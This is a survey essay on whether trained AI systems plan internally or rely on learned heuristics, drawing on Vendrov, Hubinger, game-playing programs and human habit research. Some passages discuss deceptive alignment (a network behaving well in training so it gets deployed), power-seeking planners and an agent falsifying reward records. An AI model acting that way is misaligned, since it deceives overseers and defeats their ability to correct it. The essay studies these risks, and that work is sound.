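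Ben compared AlphaGo with and without its tree search. With the search, the program simulates games it hasn't played and can find better moves if it has more time. Without it, the network plays the move that training has built into its weights, and extra time makes no difference. Ben counted only the version with the search as a planner in the strict sense. On a looser definition, he thought a network might conceivably plan in a single forward pass, but only with a very large number of layers. Another commenter made a form of the compression argument, suggesting that a large enough network would eventually simulate moves because the simplest network that played well would do so. Ben said he would probably disagree.

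Carlsmith defines planning as running something like simulations and producing output that depends partly on them. He calls this "Joe-planning". He interprets a reviewer as having a stricter notion, "Ben-planning", in which the simulations also change the agent's policy, so it might do better if it met the same problem again. A network with fixed weights could do Joe-planning in one forward pass, though Carlsmith agrees that a network with few layers probably couldn't do much of it.

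Carlsmith considers Ben-planning more dangerous, because an agent could change its behaviour without any new data. But he thinks Joe-planning is enough for his argument. An agent that simulates the results of its actions may find that gaining power would help it reach its goal, even if no earlier version of it sought power. An agent that doesn't run simulations could also seek power if it had learned heuristics that led it to, but Carlsmith finds this version of the argument less convincing. He expects many tasks to require Joe-planning, although he is surprised by how much systems seem able to do without it.

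## The case that trained AI systems will rely on heuristics

The compression argument for internal planning depends on the assumption that training favours short programs. But a short program can take a very long time to run, and a network has to produce its output in a fixed number of steps. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov, 2022) argues that this limit on computation matters much more than program length, and that trained networks are therefore much less likely to search than many alignment researchers believe.

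### A fixed budget of computation

The usual measure of a program's complexity is the length of its shortest version, which ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, for example, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Vendrov thinks it is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items and about 2.4 billion billion to sort twenty.

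Programmers often prefer short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit leads them to expect search in trained networks too. But gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights of a network of fixed size. In Vendrov's example, the network can take at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and has 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The aim of training is to find the weights that give the best approximate answer within those limits.

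Such a network can perform 5 billion operations for each decision. If it steered the delivery van by comparing 625 partial routes, it would have 8 million operations for each route. If it compared all 244 million routes for a twelve-junction trip, it would have about 20 for each. A network that picked a road directly could use all 5 billion on that choice. The limit of 50 steps may be even tighter, because a planner has to predict where one turn leads before it can consider the next. If each prediction took ten steps, the network could look five junctions ahead but would have no steps left to compare the routes.

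On some tasks, 625 rough evaluations may lead to a better choice than one careful judgement, so these figures don't prove that heuristics are better than search. But a search procedure is worth using only if it improves the decision, because a shorter program doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the network.

A commenter on Vendrov's essay disputed his claim that gradient descent favours small weights rather than short descriptions. The commenter argued that simple behaviour leaves many weights free to vary, so more settings of the weights produce it, and training from a random start is more likely to reach it. Vendrov replied that this argument needs further assumptions. He gave the example of a model that is a square grid of numbers. Its simpler versions lose some information about the input, but a random setting of the numbers almost never produces one. The example shows that the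 commenter's argument can fail, but real networks have many layers, so it may not fail for them.

### Mazes, thermostats and genomes

Vendrov expects an exception for tasks such as solving randomly generated mazes, where he thinks networks will learn to search. Such mazes have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and even a weak preference for short programs could be enough to favor search. Most streets, sentences and chess positions are much more regular than a random maze.

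His argument also applies only to search, and a system can pursue a goal without searching. A thermostat compares the current temperature with the desired one and switches the heating on or off without comparing possible actions. Vendrov borrows a distinction from the researcher Abram Demski between selection, which evaluates candidates and returns the best, and control, which is what a thermostat does. One controller can also set targets for another. In the van, one could choose the next landmark, a second could pick the road that points towards it, and a third could steer. This system would represent its goal and correct its mistakes without comparing routes. The goal compass that Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network could be part of such a controller.

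Human evolution is the standard example of a selection process that produced planners, but gradient descent differs from it in a way that may matter for search. Evolution selects DNA, and the human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections. The brain's design therefore has to be compressed, which may favour search. Hubinger and colleagues call this bottleneck an information funnel. Gradient descent does not have this bottleneck because it sets every weight directly. Future training methods might have a similar one. Vendrov's example is training spread over many computers with slow connections between them, and Hubinger and colleagues' example is a system that learns to design other networks.

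Another commenter on Vendrov's essay argued that search is central to human ability. The commenter wrote that a bundle of heuristics could not build a steam engine without first gaining the right heuristics through long evolutionary trial and error. Vendrov attributes people's success mainly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge over generations. The two explanations are compatible, because an engineer can learn about earlier engines through culture and somebody still had to work out each improvement.

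Vendrov gives AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of a capable system that probably doesn't search. He thinks it is very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before it acts, whereas AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. He is less sure about AlphaZero's network when it plays without the search code, because it was trained to imitate the results of searches.

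### Doing most of the work in training

Millidge expects advanced AI to combine planning with amortization but to rely mainly on amortization. His main reason, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, is that a learned rule saves so much computation each time the system uses it. Hubinger and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They note that many models take vastly more computation to train than to run, so it is generally better to do most of the optimization during training, which would produce a network of finely tuned heuristics.

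Millidge also points to the difficulty of planning outside board games, where chance and hidden information add to the computation. Tree search needs a list of options, and the angles of a steering wheel can't all be listed. In an open-ended world, the planner needs a suitable description of the situation before it can begin, whereas a chess program gets one from the rules of chess. Finally, people seem to rely mostly on amortized computation. They act automatically in familiar tasks and plan when a task is new and important enough. Millidge says he remains highly uncertain whether AI will develop in the same way.

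A hybrid of this kind could plan in search code or written reasoning, so his forecast doesn't require any planning inside the network. He has doubts about planning within a forward pass, but he allows that training might produce some, because solving a problem afresh may be the best way to get the right answer. As a possible early example, he mentions that language models can learn to do linear regression (fitting a line to data points) on new data in their input, perhaps using an internal procedure that improves an answer step by step.

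Millidge connects this forecast with shard theory, an account of how an agent's values develop through reinforcement learning. In this account, an agent acquires many separate tendencies ("shards"), each active in certain situations, because they led to reward in the past. It doesn't necessarily acquire the goal of maximizing reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward whenever its records show that a parcel has arrived. A planner that aimed for the reward could work out that falsifying the records is quicker than driving. An amortized robot repeats and generalizes what earned rewards in training, which was driving to the address, without calculating which action earns the most. It would falsify records only if its training had led it to that habit.

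If AI systems are mostly amortized, their safety depends on the training data as well as the reward. Millidge expects such systems to behave in new situations much as they did before, and thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely. The main danger would be a habit that generalizes badly. A planner with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its earlier behaviour. Vendrov suggests that a large, opaque network may be more predictable in practice than a short program that searches for the best way to achieve a simple goal.

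### Penalizing the time a network takes

If limited computation favours heuristics, developers might be able to prevent internal search by also penalizing running time. Hubinger and colleagues offered the speculative conjecture that a minimal circuit is never a mesa-optimizer. A circuit here is a fixed arrangement, without loops, of simple logical operations called gates. Its size can be measured by the number of gates or by the length of the longest chain of gates, and it is minimal if no other circuit that solves the same problem is smaller. The idea is that search takes extra gates, so a minimal circuit would contain the result of the search instead.

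This matters for safety because of deceptive alignment, in which a network with the wrong goal behaves well during training so that developers will deploy it. Such a network has to work out whether it is still in training, which takes time. A network with the right goal can skip this step, so a heavy penalty on running time might eliminate the deceptive one.

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that developers can't rely on this. The argument has four steps:

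1. Take a set of tasks that each require learning something new, such as sorting pictures into unfamiliar categories after seeing some examples. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well across the set works by searching for a good policy for each task and then running it.
2. Suppose that, for at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task that begins by picking one of them at random.
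4. The smallest circuit for the large task is then the same circuit, so a minimal circuit can produce deceptive behaviour.

The time penalty fails here because it applies to the whole circuit, not separately to the policy the circuit finds. A circuit that finds a policy quickly may not find the fastest policy, so the policy may still have time to check whether it is in training.

One alternative to learning is a table of stored answers. If the table needed 1,000 gates for each problem and a learning circuit needed a million in total, the learning circuit would be smaller for any set of more than 1,000 problems. But a commenter on Hubinger's essay doubted that the fastest solution would learn. People train networks to recognise images because they can't write the program directly, and a direct program would be faster if somebody could find it. Hubinger replied that some sets of problems are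 too large for this. For example, there are infinitely many bowl-shaped functions, and he doubted that any method could find their lowest points faster than something like gradient descent. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't work, but still expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

The proof therefore assumes that suitable tasks exist. Another commenter pointed out that it never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, or even the definition of deception. The proof shows that if the minimal circuit for a set of tasks has some property on one of them, there is a single task whose minimal circuit has that property.

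Vendrov rejects the premise that search is the most efficient method for the tasks and networks of modern AI. He adds that gradient descent doesn't select for minimal circuits, because it holds time and memory fixed. A network limited to 50 steps gains nothing by finishing in 40. He also notes that he is concerned with what training does by default, whereas Hubinger asked whether a time penalty could rule out deception in every case. A limit on computation could make internal search rare without ruling it out.

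### Two meanings of "search"

Vendrov and Wentworth make opposite predictions about whether training produces search, but they also use the word differently. For Vendrov, a process searches if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and it is more "search-like" the more candidates it considers. Wentworth's definition requires only that the process can turn any of a broad class of goals into a plan, however it does so. The two definitions classify several familiar cases differently:

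| Process | Compares many candidates | Accepts a broad class of goals |
|---|---|---|
| A* finding a route | yes | yes |
| A program that tries every path in one particular maze | yes | no |
| A person solving an unfamiliar problem | a few dozen at most | yes |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations | no | any set of linear equations |
| A thermostat | no | no |

In the comments on Vendrov's essay, Wentworth pointed out that people solving problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which he counts as advanced search. Vendrov calls this "not very search-like" because people evaluate so few possibilities directly. A network that worked as people do could therefore confirm both of their predictions. Planning is closer to Vendrov's definition of search because it involves comparing courses of action, but a planner may compare only two or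 three candidates, and those may be partial plans.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the terms are clear. Wentworth himself calls it wildly inefficient to list possible actions and evaluate each one, and Vendrov's argument about steps and memory applies most strongly to this kind of search. They still disagree about whether training tends to produce one procedure that can work towards many goals or a large collection of more specific rules. Suppose a network has learned to find the quickest route and is then asked for the route with the fewest right turns, which its training never covered. It could find that route if it has a general procedure that can take the new goal as input, but it will probably need more training if it has only rules for quick routes. The outcome of training is an empirical question, and it depends partly on how strongly gradient descent favours compact solutions.

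*Searching for Search* (2022) describes cases between pure heuristics and pure search. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of possibilities, and examines where those bits come from. Chess masters see familiar groups of pieces as single units, which leaves them fewer possibilities to think about, though they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. If recognizing such patterns cuts a billion possibilities to a thousand, it supplies about 20 of the 30 bits needed to pick one, and comparing the remaining thousand supplies the other 10. The player then relies on heuristics for about two-thirds of the optimization and on search for the rest.

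A network might also search through constraints instead of solutions. A chess player can look for threats first, because any good plan has to deal with an attack on the queen. Someone planning a long journey can conclude that it will involve a flight before choosing the details. A researcher who looked inside such a network for a list of candidate moves might find none, even though the network was searching.

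Transformers seem to form a rough answer in early layers and improve it in later ones. *Searching for Search* suggests that a transformer could use an early answer to identify a constraint, use the constraint to find a better answer, and repeat this a few times. The transformer would consider few candidates but could still adapt its answer to a new situation. The essay also leaves open the possibility that transformers use only a giant collection of heuristics.

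### Planning in an unpredictable world

More computation may not help a planner if the future is too uncertain. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns over long horizons. Complex computer models predict tomorrow's weather much better than simple methods do, but for a day several months away, they do little better than the simple heuristic of predicting the seasonal average.

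*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. After ten collisions, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would grow to almost ten metres, much longer than the table. Predicting two more collisions would require measurements 25 times as accurate.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance examinations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on the ability these examinations measure. The evidence is weak, because firms choose executives for many other qualities. Among the executives, those at larger firms scored higher, which suggests the ability still matters.

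Barak and Edelman also argue that agents are hard to train on long tasks because they rarely succeed and so have few successes to learn from. If an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task and each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, it gets through ten steps 35% of the time but a hundred steps only 0.003% of the time. Chess programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, but an agent in the real world usually can't. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next token. Since they wrote, developers have also trained language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, so this expectation now holds less widely.

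The best reply to these arguments is that a planner doesn't have to predict everything. AI Impacts notes that a pinball player can do better by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. A delivery firm can predict that a second depot will shorten trips in almost any traffic, even if it can't predict the traffic on a particular day next year. Money, equipment and technical knowledge are useful in many futures, so an agent can plan to acquire them without knowing which future will occur. It can also plan different responses to different events and revise them as it learns more.

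Barak and Edelman could answer that simple rules already capture such predictable trends, and "build depots near customers" is a heuristic. But choosing where to build five depots, and in what order, may still require comparing plans. A commenter on their essay added that an AI system needs only one area where elaborate long-range planning gives it a significant advantage. Barak and Edelman accept that successful long-range AI planners may be possible, and claim only that such planners would have a small advantage over people assisted by other AI systems.

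Their argument mainly concerns plans that extend over years and involve many people. According to the argument, training is unlikely to favour such plans where a simple rule would do as well. This doesn't apply to a chess game or a twelve-junction trip, where the results of each action are much easier to predict.

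## How far learned heuristics can replace search

Those who expect trained systems to rely on heuristics assume that training can supply most of what a search would otherwise find. Board games are a good test of this because researchers can run the same network with and without search code and compare how well it plays.

### When training pays for itself

The break-even calculation for the delivery firm's routing rule also applies to games. If a search takes 10,000 units of computation per move, a network takes one unit, and training the network takes a billion, the network uses less computation in total, including training, after about 100,000 moves, or 2,500 games of 40 moves each.

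If nearly all of the training computation goes into the searches that produce the examples, as it did for the delivery firm, the network must make about as many decisions as it had training examples before it reduces total computation.

The calculation assumes that the network chooses as well as the search does. If it chooses worse, its users must weigh the computation saved against the weaker decisions.

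### Learning from one's own search

The original AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play, knowing only the rules of Go, and according to its maker, DeepMind (2017), became its own teacher. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it did this. A single network looks at the board and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. During training, the program ran 1,600 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search before every move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each position in the tree, it followed the move with the highest value of

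average result + c × P / (1 + n)

where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of rounds that have already tried it, and c is the same for every move in that position. Suppose the network gives one move 40% and another 2%. After 19 rounds with the likelier move, the two fractions are equal, at 0.02. The search therefore tries the unlikely move occasionally, and returns to it more often if the results are good.

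The moves that received the most rounds were usually much stronger than the network's own first choices. So Silver and colleagues trained the network to imitate the search, by reducing

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's estimate of the result, z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), p is the network's probability for each move and π is that move's share of the search rounds. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60% of the rounds, training pushed the network towards 60%. The next search then began with better proposals and found still better moves, which became the next training examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applies the same method to other games.

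Silver and colleagues also tested how well AlphaGo Zero's network played without search, after 40 days of training and 29 million games. They used Elo ratings, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone was rated 3,055, and the full program, searching for five seconds a move, was rated 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, using a search that ran on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore brought the network alone nearly to the level that the older program reached with its networks and search combined. But under the rating formula, the network alone would win only about one in 200,000 games against the full program, although such estimates are rough when the gap is so large.

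AlphaGo Zero was also slow to learn ladders, which human beginners learn early. A ladder is a long capturing sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board. A beginner can follow it one move at a time, but a network that evaluates the board in a single pass has to recognise whether a stone on the far side will stop the ladder.

### Why the search stays ahead

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had described a similar training loop a few months earlier, which they called expert iteration. A network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a tree search (the "expert"). They compare the search to human analysis and the network to human intuition, each of which improves the other.

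They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. The expert was an ordinary tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. After learning from 400,000 of the expert's moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it, so a single run of the network chose moves about as well as 10,000 simulations did.

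The researchers then used the network to guide the search. The guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one with the same number of simulations. Using the network halved the search's speed, but the unguided search gained little from extra time. With twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against the same search with the original number. In this experiment, the network matched the search it had learned to imitate, and guiding the search with the network made it far stronger than either had been alone.

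The apprentice's strength also depended on what it was trained to copy. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned to predict the share of simulations each move received. They predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on positions where a wrong choice would hurt the chance of winning.

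### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying network size and training length. Until play was perfect, each tenfold increase in training computation raised a model's rating by about 500 points. Each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed over 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board.

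Jones then let models trained on the 9×9 board search between one and 512 positions before each move. A model given ten times as much training played equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single run of the network. At that rate, replacing a search of 512 positions with a single run takes about 200 times as much training.

This trade-off changes the break-even calculation, because a designer can replace part of the search instead of all of it. Take a system that uses a billion units of computation for training and 10,000 units per move for search. Ten times as much training adds nine billion units and cuts the search by a factor of 15, to about 667 units, so it saves more computation than it adds after about 960,000 moves. A further tenfold increase adds 90 billion units but saves only about 622 more per move, so it needs about 145 million moves to break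 even. If the rate holds, each step needs 150 times as many moves as the one before. A program that will play for millions of people should therefore rely more on training, and less on search, than one that will play only a few games. Theorists of bounded rationality expect this kind of trade-off.

Jones had expected improving play to take much less computation at run time than in training. He suggests that the rate at which training replaces search is so moderate because a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues used the same contrast to argue that varied environments favour search. A 9×9 Hex board has up to 3^81 arrangements of stones, about 4 × 10^38, so if each needed its own training, no realistic amount of training could replace a search. Jones's result shows that what a network learns in one position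 carries over to an enormous number of others. It would not carry over in a game whose rules scrambled the board unpredictably after every move, because similar positions would then have unrelated values.

The models also learned from games in which they searched 64 positions per move. The experiment therefore shows that training with search can replace search at run time, but leaves open how well a network could have learned without any search.

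*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and Pentago. If the results hold for chess and Go, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero would have been stronger for the same training with networks up to 100 times as large, though Neumann and Gros are uncertain that they do. But a larger network takes more computation each time it runs, so a program with a time limit can search fewer positions.

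### Grandmaster chess without search code

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a single network to reproduce the results of a very strong chess search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from a position and a proposed move. To play, their program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest value, with no code to work out the opponent's replies.

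The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, most of which require several correct moves in a row. Memorisation can't explain this score, since only about 1.3% of the starting positions were in the network's training data.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks and other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

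| Program | Search code | Rating in the tournament | Puzzles solved | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | none | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 ms |
| AlphaZero, network proposes a move | none | 1,777 | 56.1% | 4.5 ms |
| AlphaZero, network evaluates positions | one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127 ms |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 ms |
| Leela, network proposes a move | none | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4.3 ms |
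| Leela, network evaluates positions | one move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 ms |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 ms |
| Stockfish, as used for training | full search | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 ms |

The transformer was rated 171 Elo points below AlphaZero with search and 412 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from. With a 412-point gap, it would be expected to score about 9% against Stockfish. Search added over 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela, even compared with using their networks to look one move ahead. These comparisons are rough because the programs were trained differently and received different information about the game.

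Leela with search was 559 points stronger than the transformer and took only about twice as long per move. If a program has five milliseconds, letting Leela's network propose a move is the best choice in this table, but with a tenth of a second or slightly more, searching is better. The transformer takes about 1.5 seconds less per move than Stockfish, so it would need to play over 500 million moves, close to the number of positions it learned from, to save as much time as was spent on making its training data alone. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out how much of a search a network could replace, and they say that their networks are too slow for practical use.

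Ruoss and colleagues report that the transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) outperformed theirs at a similar size with less computation. So part of the gap came from the choice of network and training, and Ruoss and colleagues' results don't set a limit on what a network can do without search code.

### Blunders, won games and shuffled pieces

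The largest transformer was rated 2,895 on Lichess against people but only 2,299 against other programs. The two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and people tend to resign lost games while programs play on, which could explain part of the gap. But strong players who reviewed the games also found that when the transformer lost to a program, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. It tended to play risky sacrifices, which work well against people but badly against an opponent that calculates the refutation.

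The networks also had trouble finishing games they were clearly winning. In one position, a network could force checkmate in three moves or in five, and it chose the slower way. It could then keep switching between winning plans until it made a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed. The program that played on Lichess therefore used some search, but only when it was already winning easily.

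Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network in unfamiliar positions by having it play Fischer random chess, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. Its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539, so many of its learned heuristics evidently depended on the usual starting position. The researchers didn't test the larger networks this way or report how far the rating of a program with search would have fallen.

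### What planning adds during training

If a trained network still performs well without search, the search may have been useful mainly for training it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that isn't given the rules. MuZero learns a model that predicts, after each imagined step, the reward, the value of the situation and which actions are promising. Such a model can support planning without predicting what the agent will see (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

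Hamrick and colleagues tested agents on eight tasks, including video games, 9×9 Go, controlling simulated bodies and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They scored each agent on a scale where acting at random is 0% and the full MuZero is 100%. An agent that used its model to look only one step ahead in training, and didn't search when tested, had a median score of 46.7%. Using a deeper search to compute what the network should imitate raised the median to 68.5%, while using the deeper search only to choose actions during training, which gave the network better experience to learn from, raised it to 66.7%. An agent that used the deeper search for both scored 90.3%, still without searching when tested.

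Searching at run time added the last ten points or so. It made a large difference in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm, but little difference in most other tasks. Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that many popular tests of planning may not need much planning.

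Increasing search to 625 simulations per action lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the usual number, which was between 10 and 50 in most tasks. The likely reason is that errors in the learned model build up over long imagined sequences. But replacing that model with a perfect simulator typically improved the usual score by only about two points. These results suggest that more search doesn't always bring an agent closer to the ideal planner, because the agent also needs reliable estimates of what its search finds.

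Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried every action in turn, whether or not the network rated it highly. Performance collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The network's training had seldom covered the results of actions it rated poorly, so it sometimes greatly overestimated their value, and a search that compared every action was likely to pick an overestimated one.

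The researchers also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man and tested them in mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly, but made performance worse beyond 125 simulations. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but the agents still did much worse than those trained on the new mazes. They could look only part of the way ahead and had to rely on heuristics learned in the old mazes for the rest, unlike the van, which planned a whole new route around the closed bridge.

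### Search inside the network

A network may search internally even when the program around it has no search code. Ruoss and colleagues' program compares the scores of legal moves, but the network may compute each score by recognising familiar patterns or by working through a few replies in its activations. Training favoured any method that reproduced Stockfish's values. Stockfish had found those values by searching, so a network that learned a small search of its own might also have fitted them well.

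The largest network has only 16 layers, so by Vendrov's argument about sequential steps, it could do only a short search. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that more layers could allow a longer look ahead. In their comparison of small networks with the same number of weights, those with two or four layers solved about half of the puzzles or fewer, while those with eight to 32 solved around 80%. This result is consistent with both internal search and a chain of heuristics in which early layers find the attacked pieces, later ones find which defenders can't move, and the last ones estimate what a capture will win.

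The networks' successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. Monroe and the Leela team's transformer found a famous plan from a game by grandmaster Nigel Short, in which the king walks across the board to join an attack. A network could find this plan by looking many moves ahead, or by recognising that the opponent's pieces are too tied down to stop the approaching king.

The failures also don't rule out search inside the network. A short internal search would still miss long tactical sequences. Ruoss and colleagues' training data gave the same value, 100%, to a forced checkmate in three moves and a forced checkmate in five, so even a planner that aimed for that value would have had no reason to prefer the faster win. Doing badly in unfamiliar positions doesn't prove that a network relies on heuristics alone, because MuZero, which does search, also did badly in unfamiliar mazes.

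## When people plan and when they act on habit

A network that plays chess well may be searching or recognising patterns, and its moves alone don't show which. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they design experiments in which planning and habit lead to different choices.

### Fast and slow thinking

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the idea famous in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which calls the two kinds System 1 and System 2. System 1 is often described as quick, effortless, unconscious and unintentional, and System 2 as slow, effortful, conscious and intentional.

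David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that these features don't reliably occur together. For example, a practised typist intends to write a word but types it quickly and effortlessly, without consciously choosing each key. Four features that can vary separately give 16 combinations, and it isn't clear why psychologists should sort all 16 into two systems.

Defenders of the theory, including Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, replied that it doesn't depend on the whole list. They say deliberate thinking relies on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once, while automatic thinking does not. Slowness and awareness often accompany deliberate thinking but don't define it. This explains the typist, since practised typing takes little working memory. It also makes the theory less informative, because the speed of a decision no longer shows which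 kind of thinking produced it.

People can also think deliberately without planning. Someone adding up a bill uses working memory but doesn't compare courses of action. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, note that researchers have distinguished reflective from reflexive choice in many ways that are only partly compatible. They focus on the distinction between goal-directed actions and habits, for which psychologists have developed rigorous tests.

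### Testing for a habit

An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the agent knows about its result and on whether the agent wants that result now. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic test. Rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removed the lever and paired the food with illness so that the rats no longer wanted it. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training left it alone, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. The lever no longer delivers food in tests of this kind, because otherwise even a rat acting on habit could learn from the unpleasant result.

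People can form habits in the same way. Dolan and Dayan report an experiment in which volunteers learned actions that earned rewards, and the researchers then made a reward less desirable. Volunteers with little training adjusted their behaviour, while those with extensive training didn't. Gershman and colleagues mention a study in which people followed the same route through virtual mazes nine times. Most of them then overlooked half of the short cuts that became available.

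Reinforcement learning researchers usually model a habit as a stored value that rises when an action leads to a reward. But people may also repeat an action simply because they have done it often. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 70 people, who had six seconds to move a character four steps across a small grid. Each square was worth some number of points, and participants aimed for a total as close as possible to a target that changed between trials. The screen always showed a default sequence of moves and the points it would earn on average.

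The best explanation of people's choices combined planning with a tendency to repeat earlier sequences, regardless of what those sequences had earned. This tendency was much stronger in some people than in others. Afterwards, 22 participants reported that they used the default when it came close enough to the target and searched for something better when it didn't. This strategy resembles Simon's idea of an aspiration level, applied to the decision whether to plan.

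### Choosing between planning and habit

An agent that can both plan and act on habit needs some way to choose between them. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain relies on whichever system gives less uncertain estimates of the values of the available actions. Early in training, the habit system's estimates are based on little experience, so planning is more reliable. After many trials those estimates become more accurate, and habit takes over. This would explain why only the extensively trained rats kept pressing the lever.

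Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, based the choice on time as well as uncertainty. In their model, planning gives the exact value of an action but is slow, while habit gives an uncertain estimate immediately. The agent plans in order to evaluate an action only if

VPI > R × τ

where VPI is the value of perfect information (the average improvement in the choice from learning the action's exact value), R is the average reward per second, and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes.

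Suppose a rat's habit system values the left lever at 10 and the right lever at 6. The rat earns an average of 0.2 units of reward a second, and evaluating a lever by planning takes half a second, so it gives up about 0.1 units each time it does so. Early in training, each estimate has a standard deviation of 4. Learning the exact value of either lever is worth about 0.33 units, so the rat should plan. After more training, the standard deviation falls to 1. The right lever is very unlikely to be the better one, so exact information is worth less than 0.00001 units and the rat should press the left lever at once. But if both estimates were 10, with a standard deviation of 1, exact information would still be worth about 0.40 units, because even a small error in an estimate could make the wrong lever look better.

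The model therefore explains why behaviour usually becomes habitual with training, and why animals that choose between two equally good options still respond to changes in the value of an outcome, even after extensive training. Keramati and colleagues also note that rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look back and forth between the paths. The rats do this less as they gain experience, which suggests that planning takes time and that habit gradually replaces it.

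The agent calculates the value of planning entirely from its habitual estimates. This makes the calculation quick, but the result can be wrong. If a driver hears on the radio that the bridge on her usual route has closed, her habitual value for that route stays the same, and so does the calculated value of planning. She may then drive to the bridge out of habit, even though she knows it is closed. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that their model has this weakness when information reaches only the planning system, as spoken instructions can.

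### The two-step task

The best-known test of how people combine planning and habit is the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) presents it as a game about space travel. The player chooses between two spaceships. One flies to a red planet 70% of the time and a purple planet 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On each planet the player chooses between two aliens, and the chosen alien may hand over a piece of treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

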